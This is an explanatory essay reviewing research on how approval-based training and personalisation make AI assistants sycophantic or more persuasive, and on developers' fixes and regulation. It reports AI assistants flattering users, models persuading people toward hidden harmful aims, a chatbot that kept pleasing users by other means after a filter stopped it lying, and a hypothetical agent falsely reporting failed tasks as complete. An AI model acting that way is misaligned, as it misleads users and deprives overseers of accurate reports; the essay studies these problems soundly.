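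Averages also hide the cases that matter most. A dataset can show a gap of only 8.6 points overall and still strongly reward agreement when users are wrong about a personal conflict. Williams and colleagues found a more extreme example, a chatbot that behaved well towards 98% of users and badly towards the rest. A developer who checks only average ratings, average agreement or a general sycophancy test could miss both problems.

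There is good evidence that training on approval can cause sycophancy when sycophantic answers get higher ratings and little else counteracts this. The evidence that approval is the main cause of sycophancy in today's assistants is much weaker, because AI judges and personalisation can also produce it. The evidence that training on approval causes serious manipulation comes mostly from simulations.

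### Separating the causes

A developer with records of real ratings could test whether training on approval causes flattery and manipulation without exposing any users to the resulting models. It would train several copies of a model that had not yet undergone preference training, using the same method and strength of optimisation for each. One copy would learn without users' ratings and another with them. A third would learn from the same ratings, reweighted so that agreeing with a mistaken claim no longer earned more approval than correcting it. A fourth would learn from independent raters' judgements of the same conversations.

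The developer would then compare how the copies respond to false claims, one-sided accounts of quarrels and requests from users whose profiles suggest they are vulnerable. It would have to repeat each training run several times, since differences of two or three points could arise by chance. OpenAI could run a similar test on the April 2025 update. The three changes it named (user feedback, memory and fresher data) can be combined in eight ways, and training all eight versions would show whether the thumbs-up feedback caused flattery on its own or only in combination with the other changes.

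If the copy trained on users' ratings flattered more than the one trained without them, and reweighting removed the difference, the cause would be that users rate agreement highly. If reweighting left the difference unchanged, the model would be learning flattery from something else that users like, such as warmth or confidence. If the copy trained on independent raters' judgements flattered just as much, replacing users' thumbs-up with paid judgements would not solve the problem.

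## Whether personalisation increases sycophancy and persuasive power

A developer can also change how a model treats a user without further training, by giving it information about that person. The model might then agree with the user more, or become better at changing the user's mind.

Sycophancy and persuasion are different effects, though the same memory can produce either. Suppose an assistant remembers that the user with the angry message has been loyal to this friend for ten years. It could agree with the user by writing, "After all you've done for her, you have every right to be furious," or try to change the user's mind by writing, "You've stood by her for ten years. Is this how you want it to end?" Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately. The evidence that personalisation increases agreement is stronger than the evidence that it makes assistants much more persuasive.

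### A profile just before the question

The Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues includes a test of whether models agree with users when they shouldn't. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from 953 invented users, each message designed to tempt a model into agreeing, and sent them to 14 models. Sometimes they put a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or both before the message.

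| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then long science and maths text | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Long science and maths text | −1.45 |

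With nothing placed before the message, the models agreed inappropriately with roughly 22% of messages. Adding the profile raised that rate by about seven percentage points, or about a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was almost the same for high-stakes messages (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94).

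A personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different user, but another user's profile had little effect. Perhaps a friendly conversation sets a tone that the model continues, while a profile has an effect only when it fits the question. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the science and maths text slightly reduced agreement.

Users' phrasing made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any added text, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

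These figures don't show how often real assistants flatter people. Each message was written to suit a particular invented user, so the user's profile was usually relevant. A real assistant's memory is less complete, and much of it is irrelevant to the question.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with context from real users. For two weeks, 38 US students took their everyday questions to a study chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked the models ten new questions about personal conflicts. Before each question, they gave the model either one student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

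The conflicts came from Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault in any way.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
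| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini cleared the user of blame in about 30% of cases without a memory profile and about 75% with one. The profiles belonged to students who had not been involved in these conflicts, so they contained no evidence about who was at fault.

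Unlike the conversations, however, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may affect agreement more than the information about the user does, so the 45-point rise can't be attributed to memory alone.

Conversations unrelated to the students also increased agreement in some models, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In Zewe's article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Meta result conflicts with this, but the two studies used different filler conversations, and chatty exchanges about facts and writing may affect a model differently from a series of maths problems. The Llama figure is also less reliable, because the researchers had to discard 55% of its unrelated conversations after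 the model produced gibberish.

The researchers also tested whether models repeat a user's political outlook. Students read short explanations of government policies, written with and without their conversations as context, and rated how close each was to their own views. Context alone made no significant difference, but ratings were a quarter to a half of a point higher on a four-point scale when the model's description of the student's politics was very accurate than when it couldn't infer any views. A model therefore has to know something about a user's politics to echo them, although it can excuse a user it knows nothing about.

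### Advisers and debating partners

Personalisation doesn't always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with personas made from random combinations of traits such as age, education and personality. For each question, a judge model compared a reply written with a persona to one written without, and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. If it chose the persona replies 50% of the time, the persona made no difference.

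| Trait | Open-ended personal advice | Judging a personal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting the user's account of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Personas made the replies warmer and more tentative in both open-ended advice and debates. In advice, they also made the models challenge the user's account of the problem more often. But in debates, when a user only said that they agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the reply written with a persona was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons.

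Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. An adviser is expected to diagnose problems, and a user's persona can help it do so. If someone asks how to stop a flatmate leaving dirty dishes around, a model that knows the user dislikes conflict might suggest that the real problem is that the user has never complained. A debating partner is more like a peer, and may use the same information to find common ground.

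This explanation is plausible, but challenging users more doesn't necessarily mean advising them better. The researchers paired personas with questions at random, so a diagnosis based on the persona couldn't reflect anything true about the person who originally asked.

The results for personal conflicts also seem to contradict the MIT study. In both studies, members of the Reddit forum had condemned the writers of the posts, but Kelley and Riedl found that personas didn't change how much blame the models assigned to the user (50.3%). One possible reason is that they gave the models no instructions about using the persona, whereas the MIT study supplied memory profiles with a request to personalise. Another is that a list of traits may have less effect than a profile built from someone's own conversations. Testing the same profiles with and without the instruction would show which explanation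 is right.

Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of one model argue for ten rounds. Knowing the opponent's persona didn't make the defending copy give in significantly more often, but rebuttals that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. When a simulated user's immediate wish conflicted with a long-term goal, the model gave up on the goal more often the longer the user insisted, and more often still when the user appealed to personal experience. A user who has asked for help to quit smoking and now wants a cigarette could put an assistant under the same kind of pressure.

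### Memory used where it doesn't belong

An assistant may also use what it remembers when it has no reason to. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalisation. Their benchmark, *OP-Bench*, tests for it with 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. The questions check whether an assistant brings up irrelevant personal details, gives similar answers to different questions, or becomes sycophantic. Adding a memory system lowered a model's overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

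That range doesn't measure sycophancy, because three-quarters of the questions concern the other two faults. The scores for sycophancy show a large effect too, however. In this table, 100 means that the model fully resisted, and the figures with memory cover four different memory systems:

| What the model had to resist | GPT-4o-mini without memory | GPT-4o-mini with memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory |
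|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false claim | 81 | 38–44 | 89 | 56–62 |
| Taking the user's side regardless of the circumstances | 83 | 43–51 | 88 | 56–67 |
| Confirming a memory it doesn't have | 68 | 22–27 | 26 | 14–17 |

The last row covers users who refer to something they never told the assistant. Adding a memory system made both models more likely to respond as if the user had told them, even though the assistant can check what it has stored.

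Hu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. The memory systems retrieved stored details even for unrelated questions. The models then gave each token of memory, on average, more than twice as much attention (the weighting that controls how much each part of the input affects the next word) as each token of the question. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what causes a reply, but they fit the results. Filtering or condensing the memories raised the benchmark score by up to 20%, though the most effective methods often made the assistant worse at recalling what it should.

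Together, these four studies give good evidence that personal information can make a model more sycophantic, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on how the developer supplies the information. All four relied on AI judges for these results, and most of their questions were designed to invite agreement. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus changed little or not at all. Both were among the newest models in their respective studies, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

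### Early experiments on tailored persuasion

Researchers have to measure whether people change their minds to find out whether personalisation makes a model more persuasive. The first results suggested that it does. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

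In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) write that their own study found that tailoring political messages to people's demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. But they had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and expected that other experiments might find an effect.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion in live debates rather than written messages. They assigned 900 people a side on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant then debated another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

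GPT-4 with this information was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without it, raising the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised those odds by 21.9% relative to human opponents, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The original paper reported that personalised GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than the ordinary version (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. In the corrected comparison, personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07). The experiment is therefore compatible with personalisation making GPT-4 much more persuasive or no more persuasive.

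### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults across three experiments. They told 19 models to argue for particular positions on 707 political issues, and measured participants' agreement with those positions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

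The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with these details and nine more, such as age and party affiliation. In a third version, a reward model used all of this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

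| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Training on ten times more computing power (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion (two open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.50 | 8.6 |

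Personalisation increased persuasiveness by about 5%, compared with up to 51% for post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) and up to 27% for prompting. The confidence interval for personalisation, 0.22 to 0.64 points, excludes zero, but someone who wanted a more persuasive chatbot would gain far more by changing its instructions than by personalising it.

The most persuasive models made a large number of factual claims, many of them wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Confident but dubious factual claims may therefore pose a greater risk to users than arguments tailored to personal details such as their job.

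Tailoring can help only if different arguments work on different people. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect of tailoring as a sign that people respond to political arguments in fairly similar ways. Personal decisions may be different, because the relevant facts vary from person to person. This may be why tailoring had a much larger effect in the experiment on ranking drug companies as investments.

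Even without a profile, a model can tailor its arguments during a conversation by responding to each objection as the user raises it. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the user during the conversation. If so, experiments that compare conversations with and without a profile measure only the gain from knowing about someone in advance, which is less than the full effect of tailoring.

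### Hidden aims with and without a profile

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports an experiment that is closer to ordinary use than political experiments, where the chatbot openly argues for a position. In it, 1,035 people from the US and UK asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as money, health and relationships. In some groups the model had a hidden aim. This could be harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or steering them towards sponsored products, or prosocial, such as encouraging them to seek support from other people or find a cheaper option.

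Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with a statement related to the hidden aim, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the conversations used a profile based on a questionnaire about the participant's background, values and personality. The table shows how far people moved in the direction of the hidden aim:

| Hidden aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
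| Harmful | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |

Persuasion with harmful aims moved people by about ten points, while persuasion with prosocial aims had no reliable effect. Personalisation made no significant difference in either case (P = 0.35 overall), but with about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a modest effect. For harmful aims, the results are compatible with anything from a profile reducing the shift by about four points to increasing it by about five. They therefore don't conflict with the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

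The researchers attribute part of the difference between harmful and prosocial aims to a ceiling effect. Someone who already rates "I should make time for my friends" at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, whereas someone who rates "A chatbot can replace my friends" at 20 can move up by 80. If the prosocial aims were mostly to strengthen beliefs people already held, people's ratings had less room to rise.

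The ceiling probably explains some but not all of the difference. It would make prosocial shifts small, but the average shifts were slightly negative. People who give very high ratings tend to give somewhat lower ones the second time simply because answers vary, and this could hide a small positive effect. The two kinds of aim also differed in how strongly the model was instructed to persuade. Some prosocial instructions were to present several points of view and encourage users to doubt their own certainty, which is a poor way to move everyone in one direction.

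Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing people who started with the same rating. If prosocial and harmful aims then had equal effects, the ceiling would explain the original difference. If harmful aims still changed ratings more, the cause would be what the model said or the beliefs themselves.

The ceiling can't explain why profiles made so little difference to harmful persuasion, because beliefs in those groups could have shifted much further. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o already adapted its language well enough that a profile added little. Similarly, when they asked four models to predict from the transcripts how far each participant's belief would shift, adding the participant's demographic and personality data did not consistently improve the predictions. Such data may reveal little about what will persuade someone.

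### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

Even if personalisation made an assistant more influential, users might not notice. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK each discussed one of five topics with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model a position for or against the proposal being discussed, and told it to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

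People rated the model as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed with them. For example, someone who already supported higher taxes on the rich would typically find a model that agreed more convincing, but a model that opposed those taxes would typically change their view more.

Matching people's personalities had little effect, and introverts gave the introverted model lower ratings. Agreement was therefore the only kind of personalisation tested here that users liked.

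A ceiling effect is unlikely to be the main reason why agreeing models changed opinions less, since only 3% of participants had started at the end of the scale. Some of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people who happen to give an unusually strong answer in one questionnaire tend to give a milder one in the next. This would make disagreeing models look more persuasive than they were and agreeing models less so. The experiment had no group that answered both questionnaires without talking to the model, so there is no way to tell how much of the change came from this artefact. It can't explain all of the change, however, because on average people moved towards whichever position the model had been assigned.

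A developer therefore can't measure influence by asking users how persuasive an assistant was, because their answers would partly reflect whether they already agreed with it. An assistant that only repeated people's views would seem more influential than one that moved them towards a position they had opposed. Ratings were also a poor guide to influence in *DeliberationBench*. To find out whether an assistant changes people's minds, a developer has to record their views beforehand and ask again later.

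These findings also suggest that training on approval and personalisation will more often produce an assistant that agrees with its user than one that argues with them. But agreement can also influence people, by making them surer of opinions they already hold. Eder and colleagues would have missed this effect because they measured which position people took but not how certain they were. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, false beliefs usually grew through Claude confirming them.

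### Testing a memory that builds up over months

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. People talked to the persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study for nine minutes on average, and the conversations in the hidden-aims experiment took place in a single session. The MIT study collected two weeks of conversations but didn't follow the students afterwards. Only Hackenburg and colleagues checked later whether people were still persuaded, and they found that 36–42% of the total immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the part due to personalisation faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would be left.

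The personal information was also limited. A questionnaire about age, politics and personality reveals much less than an assistant could learn from six months of conversations about someone's marriage, debts and fears. Nobody knows whether that kind of memory could make a model far more persuasive, and the small effects found with short profiles don't rule it out.

To test whether personalisation increases sycophancy and persuasive power, researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant with memory for at least six months. They would randomly assign each person to an assistant that reads that person's own memories, a consenting stranger's anonymised memories, or no memories. For half of each group, the assistant would also be instructed to personalise, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the memories.

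To test agreement, the researchers would have the assistant answer questions that contain a mistake and questions about real conflicts in which the other person had also given their account. To test persuasion, they would have it argue for a harmless position chosen at random, and would tell participants about this afterwards. They would record participants' opinions and certainty before the conversation, immediately after it and a month later, along with at least one real decision.

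Agreement would be fairly easy to measure. If inappropriate agreement rose from 22% to 29%, as in the Meta study, about 600 independent replies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Persuasion is harder to measure because opinions shift for many reasons. If those shifts varied as much as in the hidden-aims experiment, researchers would need about 1,900 people per group to detect an extra two points, and about 41,000 to detect the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

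Realistically, therefore, a study of long-term users could test only whether months of memory make tailoring several times more persuasive than a short profile does. If memory doesn't have that large an effect, developers and regulators concerned about persuasion should worry more about hidden aims and inaccurate claims than about personal data. If it does, experiments so far have underestimated the risk for the people who use these assistants most.

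## Whether developers can separate approval from benefit in practice

Developers release new models every few months, so they rarely wait for studies that follow users for half a year. Some have already changed their products to reduce flattery and dependence. Such changes can alter the training reward or only suppress one behaviour. If the reward stays the same, the model may find another way to please people, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did when a filter stopped it from lying.

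### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to measure flattery in a deployed assistant and then reduce it through training. The company sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of this group, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

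An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they are a far more common topic than spirituality. Its figures imply that about a third of all the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. Typically, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

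Anthropic points to pushback as one cause of Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point, but that rate is 16 points above the average. Either pushback affects Claude much more when the subject is a relationship, or most of the sycophancy has another cause, such as the user's one-sided account at the start. Part of the link between pushback and sycophancy also comes from the grading, which counts abandoning a position under pressure as sycophancy, and this can only happen when users push back.

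### Retraining and the stress test

Anthropic collected the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship conversations around them. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. User approval played no part in this step. For these scenarios, Anthropic therefore changed the training target as well as Claude's behaviour, although it doesn't disclose in the study which other signals shaped the same models.

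Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each new model received the first part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes the test harder because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and its rate also fell across the other kinds of guidance. Mythos Preview improved too.

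In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many things change between one model and the next. The choice of test conversations may also have helped the newer models. If some were conversations that Opus 4.6 had handled badly, the test was harder for that model than for its successor. Because copies of Claude graded responses in both training and the study, the new models may partly have learned to write what Claude rates highly.

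Even a perfect grader would have judged only the replies, and a user who hears "I only know your side of this" may still go home and start the same argument. Anthropic writes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. Luettgau and colleagues followed people up and found that personal advice had helped them no more than a chat about hobbies. Anthropic's study is therefore good evidence that a developer can reduce flattery without asking users to rate it down, but it provides no evidence yet that users benefit.

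### What the companies say they are aiming for

Anthropic and OpenAI now both reject engagement for its own sake in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic used to grade the relationship scenarios, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" and not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance" against the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. Askell and Carlsmith describe flattery as "corrosive", and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

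The text draws on all three positions about what a personalised system should aim for: long-term flourishing, preferences that users endorse on reflection, and limits on the means of influence, here a near-absolute rule against deceiving people. Where these conflict, users keep the right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone has thought it over and still wants to end a friendship, Claude should presumably voice any concern and then help with the message.

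In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it had changed how it used feedback since the GPT-4o update and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. If a user asked "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT was to help them think the question through instead of answering it. OpenAI also introduced break reminders in long sessions, but its published example has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so the reminder also collects an approval signal.

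OpenAI made later changes to the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. In September 2025 it added a "No other objectives" section, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 revision discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users and developers can't override that rule, whereas avoiding sycophancy is a default. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

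OpenAI gives users' instructions more weight than Anthropic does and relies less on the model's judgement of what is good for people. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI's model should write one without first raising the ethics of the business.

OpenAI decides which user time counts as "non-beneficial". If it treats return visits as evidence of benefit, as it did in August 2025, the commitment rules out very little. Outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI applies the commitment, because OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and avoids tying it to the details of training.

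Developers can check whether a model's replies follow a written specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each point is or how often it comes up. The test also can't show whether somebody grows dependent on an assistant over several months, because it uses only short conversations, with fewer than three per point on average.

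### Commercial pressure

A company may care about its users' long-term interests and still need them to come back. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI was in a "Code Orange" over competition, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI added its rule on emotional reliance to the Model Spec in the same month.

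Approval signals are also hard to give up because they make products popular. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a press account that attributes much of GPT-4o's success to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people liked the model, and OpenAI's engineers kept using the method for later updates despite warnings from some staff.

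The Decoder, citing The Information, reported signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of training, such as ChatGPT answering a single request with several follow-up suggestions. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one model. OpenAI did not say in the release note whether it had also changed the reward used in training. If that reward still favours replies that prompt another message, the model may learn subtler teasers.

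How a company charges also affects its incentive to prolong a conversation. Suppose an assistant can solve a problem in five replies or stretch the conversation to 15. Under a flat monthly fee, the ten extra replies cost the company money and earn it nothing, although it still wants the user to be attached enough to renew. If the company sells advertising, each extra reply is another place for an advert. If it charges by use, the customer pays for the ten extra replies and may not know that five would have been enough.

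Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. It began testing adverts early the following year. The Decoder had reported that the adverts might draw on ChatGPT's memory of its users. If an assistant remembers a user's debts and its developer earns money from lenders, the developer would have a reason to influence that user, and the user's ratings wouldn't reveal the influence. Subscribers also face the wider problem, as LawZero points out, because their reactions can become training signals too.

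These incentives don't prove that any company sacrifices its users' welfare for growth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from its remaining fans, who objected partly because they found the newer model cold, Fortune reported. But OpenAI's later adjustments show how much it still relies on users' reactions. In January 2026 it shortened one model's thinking time after observing that people preferred faster responses. That month it also made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, then 19 days later made its style "more measured and grounded". OpenAI cited no evidence about users' well-being for either change of style.

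### Agents that act through a user's accounts

Personal agents do tasks for people instead of only talking to them. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI gave the examples of booking a doctor's appointment and summarising an inbox, and noted that users wouldn't need to be in the app. This weakens the incentive to prolong conversations. But the user usually sees only the agent's report, so they rate the report instead of the work.

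Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and admits that it failed the other 10. A second agent completes 80 but reports that all 100 are done, and users discover only five of its 20 failures before they rate it. If users give a thumbs-up whenever they believe a task is done, the first agent gets 90 and the second gets 95. Training on those ratings would favour the second agent, which completes fewer tasks and lies about its failures.

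When an AI agent carries out tasks, developers can often check its work without relying on the user's approval, because the work leaves records. A program can check whether an appointment exists or an email went out, which is far easier than finding out whether advice improved a friendship. The program should read the user's account directly rather than rely on the agent's own report. This check still wouldn't show whether the task was a good idea. An agent that sends an angry message within seconds does what the user asked, but it also removes the delay in which the user might have reconsidered.

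OpenAI addressed part of this in September 2025, when it added principles for agents to the Model Spec. Under these principles, an agent should stay within the scope the user agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. An agent that saved the angry message as a draft would follow them better than one that sent it unasked. But the agent itself reports what it did, so a developer that rewards agents for reports users like gives them an incentive to play down what went wrong.

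### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable user might think they were talking to a human, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Operators must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

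None of these duties restricts what an operator trains its chatbot to maximise. A company could send every reminder on time and still reward the model for bringing users back each day. An earlier version of the bill came closer, as it would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also focuses on crisis protocols and reminders that the chatbot isn't human. The EU's ban on manipulation depends on the techniques used and the harm, not on what the developer was optimising.

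Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would forbid providers from making psychological control, addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. That wording might miss a company that aims only for user satisfaction and produces dependence by accident. To catch such a case, a regulator would need to see which signals went into the reward and what happened to users afterwards.

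### The constraints compared

The table compares the main methods that developers and researchers have tried.

| Constraint | Signal changed | Tested? | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting long-term satisfaction | Later approval counts for more | OpenAI announced it without results | Satisfaction is still approval |
| Grading synthetic scenarios against written principles | An AI grade replaces the user's rating | Yes, on replies; sycophancy roughly halved | Says nothing about outcomes |
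| Sycophancy tests before release | None, but a bad result can block a model | In use at OpenAI since the GPT-4o update | Can miss flattery aimed at a few users |
| Filtering harmful conversations out of training | Fewer high ratings for bad advice | On simulated users, with mixed results | The model can learn from what the filter misses |
| Rating advice after its consequences | A later rating replaces the immediate one | On 200 people in a simulated shop | The assistant can talk users out of regret |
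| Penalising changes in preferences | Earlier preferences also count | In simulation | Also discourages welcome changes |
| Break reminders | None | OpenAI announced them without outcome data | The replies stay the same |

Rating advice after its consequences are known is the only method that has led to measurably better results for real people, and that was in an experiment where they chose products. Anthropic's method has the best evidence from a deployed assistant, but that evidence concerns the assistant's replies rather than outcomes for users.

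### What would show that a fix works

Companies could start by disclosing which user signals they include in the reward, roughly how much weight each one has, and which measure they use to decide whether to release a model. They could also list the releases for which approval and other evidence disagreed, and what they did in each case. That list would include the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that this version, known internally as "HH", was chosen because people who had it came back more often. Outsiders would learn more about a company's real target from a dozen such decisions than from its published principles.

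Companies can also collect evidence of whether users are better off, which disclosure wouldn't provide. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than four million conversations from 4,076 people, whom they also surveyed, and recruited 981 people for a controlled study. The MIT Media Lab reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but cautions that this doesn't prove the use caused them.

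To test a fix, a developer needs two versions of a model that differ only in that fix. Anthropic could train one copy with its synthetic relationship scenarios and one without, randomly assign volunteers who want relationship advice to one copy or the other, and ask them a month later whether they regretted anything.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large, because most conversations contain no sycophancy to remove. Suppose the fix halves sycophancy in ordinary use, from 25% of relationship conversations to 12.5%, and regret rates match the invented figures from the angry-message example, 50% after validation and 20% otherwise. Overall regret would fall from 27.5% to 23.75%. The developer would need answers from about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's sample contained about 4,500 relationship conversations, so a large provider could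 find enough people even if most declined to take part.

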